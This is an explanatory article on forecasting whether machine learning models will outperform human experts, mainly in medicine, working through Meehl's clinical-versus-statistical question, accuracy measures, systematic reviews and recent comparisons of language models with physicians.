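# Predicting When Machine Learning Will Outperform Human Experts and When It Will Fail

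## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Forecasting whether a machine learning model will outperform human experts means estimating, before anyone has tried the model in a given place, how its accuracy there will compare with theirs. Medicine supplies most of the evidence, because hospitals run such models on scans, laboratory results and live patient records while clinicians judge the same cases. A model's accuracy in a new place is hard to predict. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's health system. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, far below its developer's figures. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*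 (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch, which Duke University in North Carolina built for the same condition, at four emergency departments in Ohio. It scored between 0.91 and 0.96, about as well as it had at Duke.

### Meehl's question

Comparisons of this sort are older than computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. For each man he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of offence and the number of earlier offences, were favourable, weighting them equally. Prison psychiatrists also judged the men's prospects. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and that they left many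 cases undecided, while the count covered everyone. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that had two inputs, an aptitude test and the high school record. The counsellors had both inputs plus a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They did as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, posed this question in general terms in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a clinician who informally weighs a set of facts about a person predicts what will happen better than a formula that uses the same facts. In the 20 or so studies he had, the formula did at least as well as the clinician in all of them, or all but one, depending on how one scores a disputed result.

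Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, spells out how narrow the question is. It covers problems with a short list of possible outcomes and with data that a machine can read, and it judges both sides by their average over many cases. The averaging does much of the work. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with identical records develop sepsis. A forecaster who has only the record must give all of them the same probability, *p*. Let the penalty for each patient be the squared distance between *p* and the outcome, counting sepsis as 1 and no sepsis as 0 (statisticians call the average penalty the Brier score). It comes to

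0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*²

and it is lowest at *p* = 0.3, where it equals 0.21. A clinician who put the chance at 0.5 for these patients would average 0.25. Recht shows that the result does not depend on this particular penalty. Whatever scoring rule people fix in advance, the best prediction depends only on that rule and on how often the outcome occurs among people with the same data. On these terms nobody can beat a formula that has the rates right.

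That leaves two ways for the clinician to outperform the formula. First, the formula may have the rates wrong. It estimates them from past cases, which may be few or incomplete, and the rates change over time. Recht notes that statistical rules lose accuracy quickly unless someone keeps updating them. Second, the clinician may know something the record leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this week. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula. Meehl accepted this, but replied that one should count how often a clinician's exceptions turn out to be right.

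For the comparison to settle anything, the two sides have to meet on fair terms. Meehl proposed ground rules in 1954, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, who had already discussed the research together in a 1989 article, restate the most important ones:

- The clinician and the formula should work from exactly the same data.
- The formula's score should not profit from chance patterns in the cases its builders used. Researchers can guard against this by scoring it on fresh cases, by giving every factor equal weight as Burgess did, or by using so large a sample that the weights hardly move.

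Most researchers have followed the rule about chance patterns, but they have often broken the one about equal data, usually by giving the clinician more. This makes a win for the formula more convincing, but a win for the clinician could be due to either better judgment or the extra data. Dawes and colleagues cite a hospital study in which a critical care doctor predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for the severity of illness. The doctor had taken a history and examined the patients, and may well have noticed things that the scoring system didn't include.

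Meehl wanted to know which way of combining the same facts is better. A hospital choosing a model usually wants to know whether the model will do better than the hospital's own doctors, who will keep examining their patients and so may have facts the model lacks. A forecast can address either comparison, but it should state which.

### Three kinds of system

Burgess's count and a modern chatbot both fall under "algorithm", yet a forecaster has very different things to go on in the two cases.

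A fixed formula, such as Burgess's count, is a rule whose weights and cut-offs people set in advance. Another example is the SIRS criteria, well known in sepsis care, which count how many of four signs (temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count) fall outside set limits. Because nobody has tuned such a rule closely to one set of cases, it has little accuracy from tuning to lose on new cases. Grove and Meehl regard the usual drop in accuracy on new cases as negligible for Burgess's count.

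A task-trained model gets its weights from past cases of one job, such as predicting sepsis or reading mammograms. Both sepsis models at the start of this section are task-trained, although the Epic model was a fairly simple regression and Sepsis Watch is a neural network. Training can greatly improve accuracy. In *Machine Learning Model to Identify Sepsis Patients in the Emergency Department*, the trained model scored 0.86 in internal validation, on the scale from 0.5 to 1, and the SIRS count scored 0.68. The trained model's performance dropped on patients from a second institution.

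A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is one that people apply to many tasks it was not specifically built for. It may have no score on the task in question, in which case the forecaster has to infer one from its results on other tasks.

### The basic measures, worked on ten patients

Every measure of accuracy requires a reference standard, the source of the answers that count as correct, such as a biopsy, a later outcome or a panel of experts. The choice of standard can change how accurate a model appears. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about the tool's accuracy partly because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to a health system or its patients.

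Here are ten invented patients, each with a model's predicted probability of sepsis and the diagnosis from the reference standard.

| Patient | Model's probability | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | sepsis |
| B | 80% | sepsis |
| C | 60% | no sepsis |
| D | 50% | sepsis |
| E | 40% | no sepsis |
| F | 30% | no sepsis |
| G | 20% | sepsis |
| H | 15% | no sepsis |
| I | 10% | no sepsis |
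| J | 5% | no sepsis |

Suppose the hospital sends an alert at 50% or above, which means it sends one for A, B, C and D. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. The model flagged three of the four patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity is 3/4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here five out of six, or 83%.

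Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off as well as the model. If the hospital lowers the cut-off to 20%, the same model flags everyone from A to G, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 50%. The cut-off needed to reach a given sensitivity also varies between health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that Epic's second sepsis model would catch 60% of cases with a cut-off of 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another.

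AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without requiring a choice of cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The sepsis models' scores of 0.63 and 0.91 to 0.96 are AUROCs. Among the ten patients, the four with sepsis and the six without form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A and B each outrank all six patients without sepsis, which makes 12 correct pairs. D outranks five of them (all but C) and G outranks three, which brings the total to 20. The AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

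AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a serious fault in calibration, which is the agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens. The ten probabilities average 40% and four of the ten patients had sepsis, so overall the two agree. A proper check would compare them within groups of patients with similar scores, which takes far more than ten people. Halving every probability would leave the order and the AUROC of 0.83 unchanged, but the average would fall to 20%, half the true rate. The highest score would then be 45%, and a hospital that kept its cut-off at 50% would never get an alert.

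These figures describe how a model performs on one set of patients. A developer normally reports results on cases held back from its own data. Valan, Prakash and colleagues report in *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the preprint of the Ohio study, that the model's builders at Duke trained it on 80% of their records and kept the rest for validation and testing. External validation is a harder test, in which researchers run the finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it. Scores often fall in this test because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the model and the data it is later applied to. The patients may differ, and so may the way their care is recorded. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) note in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* that hospital routines affect which measurements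 are missing from a patient's record.

### The forecast as a sum

The quantity to forecast is the margin, which is the model's score minus the experts' score on the same cases and by the same measure. A clinician who flagged A, B, C, D and G among the ten patients above would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83%. The model, with its cut-off at 50%, had the same specificity but a sensitivity of 75%, so its margin on sensitivity is −25 points. The whole gap comes from patient G, whom the model missed. With only four septic patients, one patient changes sensitivity by 25 points, and single patients also affect the results of small studies of real models, though by less.

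Before a local test exists, the forecaster has to assemble the margin from parts:

**expected margin = development score − transfer loss − experts' score on the same cases**

The development score is the model's result on cases its builders held back from their own data. Transfer loss is the drop in performance between those data and the new setting. If a model scores 85 in development, where experts score 80, it is 5 points ahead. If it then loses 8 points at a new hospital, where experts also score 80, it scores 77 and is 3 points behind.

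A loss of 8 points, counting AUROC in hundredths, is realistic. Valan and colleagues cite work by Moor and colleagues in which the AUROC of sepsis models fell from 0.84 on internal data to 0.76 on external data. But the loss varies. The sepsis model that Shashikumar and colleagues built lost about 3 points when they moved it to a second hospital's intensive care patients and less than 1 point in the emergency department. For the first Epic model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

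The other terms are uncertain too. A development score can be too high if the builders tried many versions and reported the best. The experts' score has to be measured on the new hospital's cases, and often nobody has done this. If those cases are harder and the local experts score only 74, the same model, scoring 77, is 3 points ahead of them.

The forecast should therefore be a probability. Suppose the forecaster's typical error (the standard deviation) is 2 points for the development score, 5 for the transfer loss and 3 for the experts' score. If the errors are independent, their squares add up to 4 + 25 + 9 = 38, and the combined error is the square root of 38, or about 6.2 points. The forecast margin is then −3, give or take 6.2. If the combined error follows a bell curve, the model has about a 31% chance of beating the experts, so a flat prediction that it will lose would be wrong nearly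 one time in three. Assuming independence is a simplification, because a hospital with unusually complicated patients may lower both the model's score and the experts' score, and the two errors then partly cancel.

A probability also lets people with different needs use the same forecast. Grove and Meehl argued that a tie should count in favour of the formula because it generally costs less. If a hospital accepts that argument and would use the model as long as it came within 2 points of the experts, the model has a 44% chance of meeting that requirement. Better information also changes the probability. If a local check confirmed the 8-point loss and cut the typical error in that estimate from 5 points to 1, the model's chance of beating the experts would fall from 31% to 21%.

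## How often models have outperformed clinicians

A forecast of whether a model will outperform clinicians can start with a base rate, which is how often models have won comparable past contests. The contests that a forecaster treats as comparable form the comparison class. Reviewers have been counting such contests for decades, and the model's starting chance of winning is either about one in three or more than two in three, depending on the count.

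### Formulas against clinical judgment

The count most favourable to models comes from psychology. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians with a formula or another mechanical rule on questions of health and behaviour. The formula clearly did better in 63 studies and the clinician in 8, while the two were about equal in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

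The team also looked for study features that predicted whether the clinicians or the formula would win, and found almost none. The formula's advantage held across different kinds of prediction, and experienced clinicians did no better against it than inexperienced ones. In seven of the eight studies that clinicians won, they had more data than the formula, which looks like an example of Meehl's broken leg. But clinicians also had extra data in many studies that they lost or tied, and across the whole collection it did not help them. Clinicians even did worse relative to the formula when they had access to an interview. These studies therefore give forecasters no reason to favor clinicians simply because they will talk to the patient.

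### Prognosis and diagnosis in hospitals

Medical reviews have been much less favourable to models. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies of prognostic models, which estimate what will happen to a patient, such as death or a complication. Of the 124 usable comparisons, 31 (25%) favoured the model, 35 (28%) favoured the clinicians and 58 (47%) showed no significant difference. The median AUROC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. Models were better calibrated, but only four studies compared calibration.

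*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies with 46 comparisons between rules and clinicians, covering conditions from ankle fractures to blood clots in the lung. It compared how many patients the rule and the clinicians each classified as free of the disease, and how many of those patients actually had it. A rule that does better on the first measure spares patients further tests, and one that does better on the second misses fewer cases. The rule did not do better on both measures in any of the 46 comparisons.

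One of their studies, of 8,138 emergency patients with a possible clot in the lung, shows why. The PERC rule, a checklist, caught 96% of the clots, and the clinicians caught 71%. But the rule cleared only 24% of the patients, while the clinicians cleared 67%. Clots were present in 1.3% of the patients the rule cleared and 3.0% of those the clinicians cleared. Which is better depends on how one weighs a missed clot against an unnecessary scan. Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences they found come from where each side sets its cut-off, with neither side better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. In another study, of 7,940 patients, the Wells score and the clinicians had similar cut-offs and nearly identical results. Sensitivity was 68% for the score and 69% for the clinicians, and specificity was 72% and 70%.

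### Why the counts disagree

Formulas outperformed clinicians in 46% of the comparisons in Grove and colleagues' collection and did worse in 6%, while the prognostic models in Colunga-Lozano and colleagues' review did better in 25% and worse in 28%. Part of the gap may come from what the clinicians knew. In many of the studies Grove and colleagues collected, clinicians had the same data as the formula, as Meehl's rule requires, or more. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues accepted any observational study with a direct statistical comparison, and in such studies the doctor has often examined the patient. This can't be the whole explanation, since extra data did not help clinicians in Grove's collection. But extra data could matter more in a hospital, where it may be the patient's colour or breathing, than in a psychologist's office.

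The reviewers also counted wins differently. Suppose a model is right about 40 of 50 patients and the doctors are right about 35 of the same 50. In 10 cases only the model is right, and in 5 only the doctors are. A reviewer who goes by the size of the gap, as Grove and colleagues did, would score 80% against 70% as a win for the model. A reviewer who goes by statistical significance would score it as no difference, because two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. With 500 patients and the same proportions, the split would be 100 to 50, which is highly significant. "No significant difference" can therefore mean that the two sides were equal or that the study was too small to detect a difference.

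Grove's 136 results come from 136 studies, but the 124 prognostic comparisons come from only 29, an average of more than four each. A study that tested five scores against four groups of doctors would contribute 20 results, a sixth of the total, all from one set of patients. If the 124 results were independent, the typical error in the 25% figure would be about 4 points. If the results within each study always agreed, they would be equivalent to only 29 independent results, and the error would be about 8 points.

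Most of these studies have weaknesses that could have shifted the result. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of their 41 studies as being at high risk of bias. That rating does not show whether any bias favoured the rule or the clinicians, but a study's methods sometimes suggest the direction. Sanders and colleagues note that researchers often calculated the rule's result afterwards from stored data without making clear whether they already knew who had the disease, which probably favours the rule. But they accepted only results from external validation, which removes the common advantage of testing a rule on the data used to develop it.

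### Models that read images

Reviews of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, usually pool accuracy across studies rather than count how often models beat clinicians. Three reviews from 2026 cover different diseases. One of them, *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, compares models with human graders at detecting macular degeneration that needs referral to a specialist, using the same photographs of the eye. Their performance was practically equal, with the models' sensitivity 0.98 times the graders' and their specificity 1.02 times. If the graders caught 90 of every 100 eyes that needed referral, a model would catch about 88, and if they correctly cleared 90 of every 100 others, it would clear about 92.

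HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) reports another near-tie, from a review by Sara Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology*. They pooled 11 studies with more than 2,500 patients and 50 dermatologists. All 11 were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the comparison before the patients arrived, which makes it harder to choose cases that suit the model.

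Models had a clearer lead in finding aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* reports that models caught 93% of cases and clinicians 79%. Models also raised slightly more false alarms, in 11% of patients without a tear compared with 8% for clinicians. The models' figures come from external validation, but only four studies with 13 clinicians made the comparison, and the plausible ranges for the share of cases caught overlap slightly.

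### Language models against physicians

Until recently, physicians outperformed general-purpose models in reviews. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) covers the most studies but is now mainly of historical interest. It pooled 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024, of which only 17 compared a model with physicians. Expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 27.1), while non-experts were effectively level with them, at 0.6 points more accurate. Most of the evidence concerned two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5. Several newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the experts, although few studies had tested them.

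*Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (2025) covers 30 studies. The professionals were more accurate in 20 and the language model in 10. These counts include both near ties and large gaps. In one study the model scored 50.4% and the eye specialists 50.3%, while in another a radiologist got every case right and the model got 54%. Where a study had tried several models, the reviewers kept only the best one. This favors the models, because a hospital has to choose its model before seeing the results.

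The newest systematic review, *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, June 2026), covers models that take in both images and text. It found conflicting evidence on how well they diagnose on their own.

### Studies that never appeared

A base rate drawn from published studies will be wrong if some results are more likely to be published than others. Reviewers check for this with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the large ones, so if one side has fewer, some studies may be missing. Takita and colleagues' plot was lopsided (p = 0.045), which suggests publication bias but doesn't show how many studies are missing.

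A forecaster can at least work out how much it would matter. Imagine 100 studies in which models win 50 and lose 50. If researchers publish 90% of the wins and 60% of the losses, readers see 45 wins and 30 losses, and the apparent win rate is 60%. In terms of odds,

**published odds = true odds × (share of wins published ÷ share of losses published)**

so dividing the published odds by the ratio on the right recovers the true ones. Here 1.5 ÷ 1.5 gives even odds, or 50%. Nobody knows the real ratio for these comparisons. A reasonable practice is to try a few values and see whether the forecast changes enough to matter.

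Physicians did better than language models in 20 of the 30 studies, even though the models may also have had an advantage. More than a third of the studies used at least some cases from published case reports, which may have been in the models' training data.

### How fast the record ages

An old comparison between doctors and the Wells score is still informative, because the score stays the same and doctors change slowly. Comparisons with language models go out of date faster. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) estimate that a model family lasts six to nine months before a newer one supersedes it. They reviewed 11,628 medical publications and, where they could, measured the time from the release of the newest model a study named to the study's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months)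 at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

Some of the increase in lag is automatic, because a discontinued model gets a quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept the mix of model families they used in 2023, the average lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. They switched to newer models, but only fast enough to offset 56% of the automatic increase.

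The studies that a careful forecaster would trust most tend to be the most out of date. After allowing for publication date, randomised trials covered models 4.6 quarters older than ordinary studies did, and reviews covered models 3.5 quarters older, while preprints were about one quarter more current. The trials lagged mainly because many tested model families that were no longer being developed, rather than because the research was slow. Developers had stopped updating the family tested in 62% of the trials, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. It therefore helps to look up which model a study used and when that model came out, and to give less weight to the date on the paper, though half of the randomised trials did not give enough detail to identify the version.

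The 15.8-point lead of expert physicians shows what ageing can do to a base rate. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 45 months before December 2026. At six to nine months per generation, it is five to seven generations old. If models have gained *g* points a year on experts since then, and the experts have stood still, the lead disappears once

3.75 × *g* = 15.8

which gives *g* = 4.2 points a year. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead, the required gain is somewhere between 1.2 and 7.2 points a year.

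Models have probably improved faster than that. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites results from HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, on which GPT-4o scored 32% and o3, which OpenAI released about a year later, scored 60%. The scores measure answer quality and do not convert directly into diagnostic accuracy, but accuracy could have risen by much less than 28 points and still have improved faster than that.

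Direct comparisons from 2026 are consistent with this. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence versus 263 pediatric clinicians for childhood exanthems* tested three chatbots on 61 questions about childhood rashes. ChatGPT got 53 right, Gemini 50 and Copilot 44, against a median of 46 for specialists and 41 for doctors in training. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on about 150 primary care cases. For the choice of tests and examinations, the physicians scored 66.9 out of 100 and the systems between 72.1 and 90.3. For initial treatment, the physicians scored 61.2 and the systems between 62.9 and 86.6. Reviewers rated 20.7% of the physicians' cases poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% to 14.0% for the systems. The 100-point scale was exploratory, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact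 gaps. Anyone relying on the 2025 reviews would have been surprised that all five systems outscored the physicians on both measures.

### From the record to a starting probability

To turn a count into a probability, we have to decide how to treat ties. We can count only the model's clear wins, or we can split the ties evenly, assuming that a model that performs about as well has a 50% chance of being slightly better. The table shows both results for the four reviews that give counts.

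| Comparison class | Model ahead | About level | Clinicians ahead | Clear wins only | Ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas (Grove and colleagues) | 63 | 65 | 8 | 46% | 70% |
| Prognostic models (Colunga-Lozano and colleagues) | 31 | 58 | 35 | 25% | 48% |
| Diagnostic rules (Sanders and colleagues) | 9 | 31 | 6 | 20% | 53% |
| Language models (*Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*) | 10 | 0 | 20 | 33% | 33% |
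| Average | | | | 31% | 51% |

In the row for diagnostic rules, the nine wins are comparisons in which the rule missed a similar share of cases and cleared more patients. The six losses are those in which the rule missed a larger share without clearing more patients. The remaining comparisons count as level, which favors the rules, because some of them may have cleared fewer patients than the clinicians did.

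How ties are counted changes the average by 20 points, so the forecast has to specify whether a tie is a success. A hospital that counts ties as successes, as Grove and Meehl recommended, would add all of them to the wins and get a starting probability of 94% from Grove's collection or 72% from the prognostic models.

The average of 51% is a reasonable guess for a forecaster who knows only that a model will be compared with clinicians, but forecasters nearly always know more. If the model is a simple formula and the clinicians will see only the same file, Grove's 70% is the closest match. If the model is a risk score and the doctors have examined their patients, 48% is closer. For a model that reads images, the three reviews from 2026 amount to one lead for the model and two near-ties, or 67% counting each near-tie as half a win, though three results are very little evidence.

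The choice is hardest for a current language model. Suppose that in December 2026 a hospital wants to know whether the best available one will diagnose written cases more accurately than its own physicians. Models won 10 of the 30 older comparisons, or 33%, but those mostly tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A forecaster could give the older studies less weight and add the two comparisons from 2026, where the best model finished ahead both times. If each old study counts for a tenth of a new one, the 30 count as 1 win and 2 losses, and adding the 2 new wins makes 3 out of 5, or 60%. If instead the weight halves with every model generation and five generations have passed, each old study counts for 1/32, and the estimate is 79%.

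Both weights are only judgments, and two recent studies are not a systematic sample. If wins were 1.5 times as likely as losses to be published, correcting for that would lower the 79% to 71% and the 60% to 50%.

Evidence about the particular model can narrow these differences, but it takes a lot of evidence to remove them. If a small local test gives a result that is three times as likely when the model is better than the physicians as when it is not, Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's starting odds by three. A forecaster who started at 33% moves to 60%, one at 51% moves to 76%, and one at 79% moves to 92%. If the hospital wanted to be 90% sure before going ahead, only the forecaster who started at 79% would recommend it.

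## Setting up a fair comparison with experts

Whether a model appears to beat physicians depends partly on how researchers set up the comparison. They choose the cases, the experts and the information each side may use. They also decide what counts as a correct answer and how much each kind of error matters. Forecasters have to state these choices, because different choices can change which side comes out ahead. Two studies published in *Science* in 2026 show how much each choice can change the result.

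### The two studies

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. Five tested o1-preview, an early version, on written cases. The sixth tested the finished o1, released in December 2024, on the records of 76 real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two physicians read what the record contained at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after an emergency physician's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time, they listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

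| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model beat one physician by 12 points and the other by 17. It beat the average of the two by 14 points at triage, 15 after the emergency physician's evaluation and 7 at admission.

The other study tested MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the panel's work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an early version, and the *Science* paper followed in October 2026. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The player, a physician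 or an AI system, then asks questions and orders tests, and a second language model, the Gatekeeper, answers from the full case file. The case ends when the player commits to a single diagnosis.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the main results from the *Science* paper. On 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO got 83.2% right and generalist physicians with reference materials got 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%.

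### Which cases

The journal publishes cases because they are difficult and instructive. As Nori and colleagues point out, none of the patients are healthy or have a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. A doctor or system that always suspects something rare would not score worse for it on these cases.

The mix of rare and common diseases in a test can change which side wins. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80% of rare cases and 88% of common ones, while physicians get 30% and 95%. On a test made up entirely of rare diseases, the model leads by 50 points. In a clinic where 5% of patients have a rare disease, the model scores 87.6% and the physicians 91.8%, so the physicians lead by about 4 points. A forecaster who assumed the model's 50-point lead would hold in the clinic would pick the wrong winner. The two sides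 tie when rare diseases make up about 12% of cases.

The two sets of cases in the Microsoft study differ in a similar way, though less sharply. MAI-DxO scored 3 points lower on the emergency cases than on the journal cases, while the physicians scored 11 points higher. MAI-DxO's margin over the physicians was 47 points on the journal cases and 34 on the emergency cases. Even the emergency cases were not typical of an emergency department. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), they came from admitted patients and had to have an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, which would exclude patients whose illness was never explained.

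For the Boston test, the researchers picked patients at random from a two-week period, so they could not choose cases that suited the model. But according to the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), they picked only from patients admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. The 67% therefore does not measure how well o1 would recognise patients who were not ill enough to stay.

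A model's training data may also have included published cases. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's performance on journal cases from before and after its training data ended. The model's list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.59), but the percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest benefit from memory. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases until they had finished designing their system, which did about as well on those as on the rest. Together, these checks make it unlikely that memorised answers explain leads as large as those on the journal cases.

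### Which experts, and what they may look up

In the 2025 version of the Microsoft study, 21 physicians worked without search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They averaged 19.9% on the 56 newest cases. In the *Science* paper, physicians without references got about 22%, and those with references got 36%. Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* reports that the references included textbooks and the internet.

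MAI-DxO's score of 83% is the same in both comparisons, so the margins are

83 − 22 = 61 points without references

83 − 36 = 47 points with references.

Letting physicians look things up cut the model's lead by 14 points, or nearly a quarter, assuming the physicians in the two conditions were otherwise alike. Someone who read only the first comparison would overestimate the model's lead over doctors working as they normally do.

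Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because the original cases are online, so a physician with a search engine could find the published answer, and because some search engines add AI-written summaries. The ban means their study measures what physicians can do from memory. That is reasonable to study, but a hospital's doctors have references, so a forecast for that hospital should use the score of physicians who have them too. The emergency cases are better for measuring that score because no journal article reveals the diagnosis.

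The time experts are given also affects the comparison. The physicians in the 2025 test spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as they could. A doctor with a baffling patient on the ward would normally take longer and talk to colleagues.

That doctor would also call in a specialist. All 21 physicians were generalists, 17 in primary care. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists and medical teams usually handle cases this complex, and that the *Science* paper did not include them. Nori and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of these cases, and ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on who would otherwise see the patient. The generalists' score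 is the relevant one for a remote clinic with one general practitioner, but it is probably too low for a teaching hospital, and neither version of the study shows by how much.

Individual physicians also differ widely. The best of the 21 scored 41%, twice the average. The two physicians in Boston were 5 points apart at triage and 9 at the later stages. Both specialized in internal medicine, which suits patients on their way to a medical ward, but emergency physicians might have done better or worse at triage. Only these two were compared with the model on real patients, since the hundreds of physicians mentioned in the paper's summary took part in the experiments with written cases.

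The model's setup needs the same scrutiny. UA.News reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, correctly diagnosed 78.9% of the complex cases at an estimated $8,400 in tests per case. Adding MAI-DxO's panel raised accuracy by about four points and cut testing costs by about $3,000 per case. On the emergency cases, the panel made no significant difference to accuracy or cost. The panel helped weaker models much more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%. If those figures are for the journal cases, as seems likely, a hospital that ran Gemini 2.5 Flash without the panel would see a lead of about 10 points over physicians with references, compared with 47 points in the headline result.

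### The objection that text handicaps physicians

Both studies gave the physicians only text. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey or struggling to breathe, and can hear distress in their voice. Critics can therefore argue that the comparison left out much of what physicians are good at and tested them on reading, which suits a language model.

Brodeur and colleagues reply that their study measured how both the model and the clinicians performed on text. They agree that clinicians routinely use sights and sounds, and add that current models appear to be weaker at reasoning about such inputs, so new tests will have to cover them. They describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept for second opinions. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, stresses that the model coped with the messy records of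 a real emergency department, but concedes that it would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

The reply is a good answer to Meehl's question of which side makes better use of the same facts, but a hospital needs to know how the model compares with doctors who have seen the patient. At triage, o1 was right for 51 of the 76 patients, the first physician for 42 and the second for 38. To match o1, the first physician would have needed to get 9 more right out of the 34 they missed, or about one in four, and the second 13 more out of 38, or about one in three. Seeing the patients might have helped them that much, but we can't assume so, since extra information did not generally help the clinicians in Grove and colleagues' collection.

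The second part of the objection is that the text came from people who had seen the patient. According to the preprint, the triage record included the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. Later records added the emergency physician's examination and reasoning, and then the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. So o1 was working from clinicians' observations and sometimes from their conclusions. This may be why its lead was smallest at admission, when everyone could read what the treating doctors thought. The result supports a forecast about o1 as a second reader of records written by clinicians, but it provides little evidence about a model that would have to gather the facts itself.

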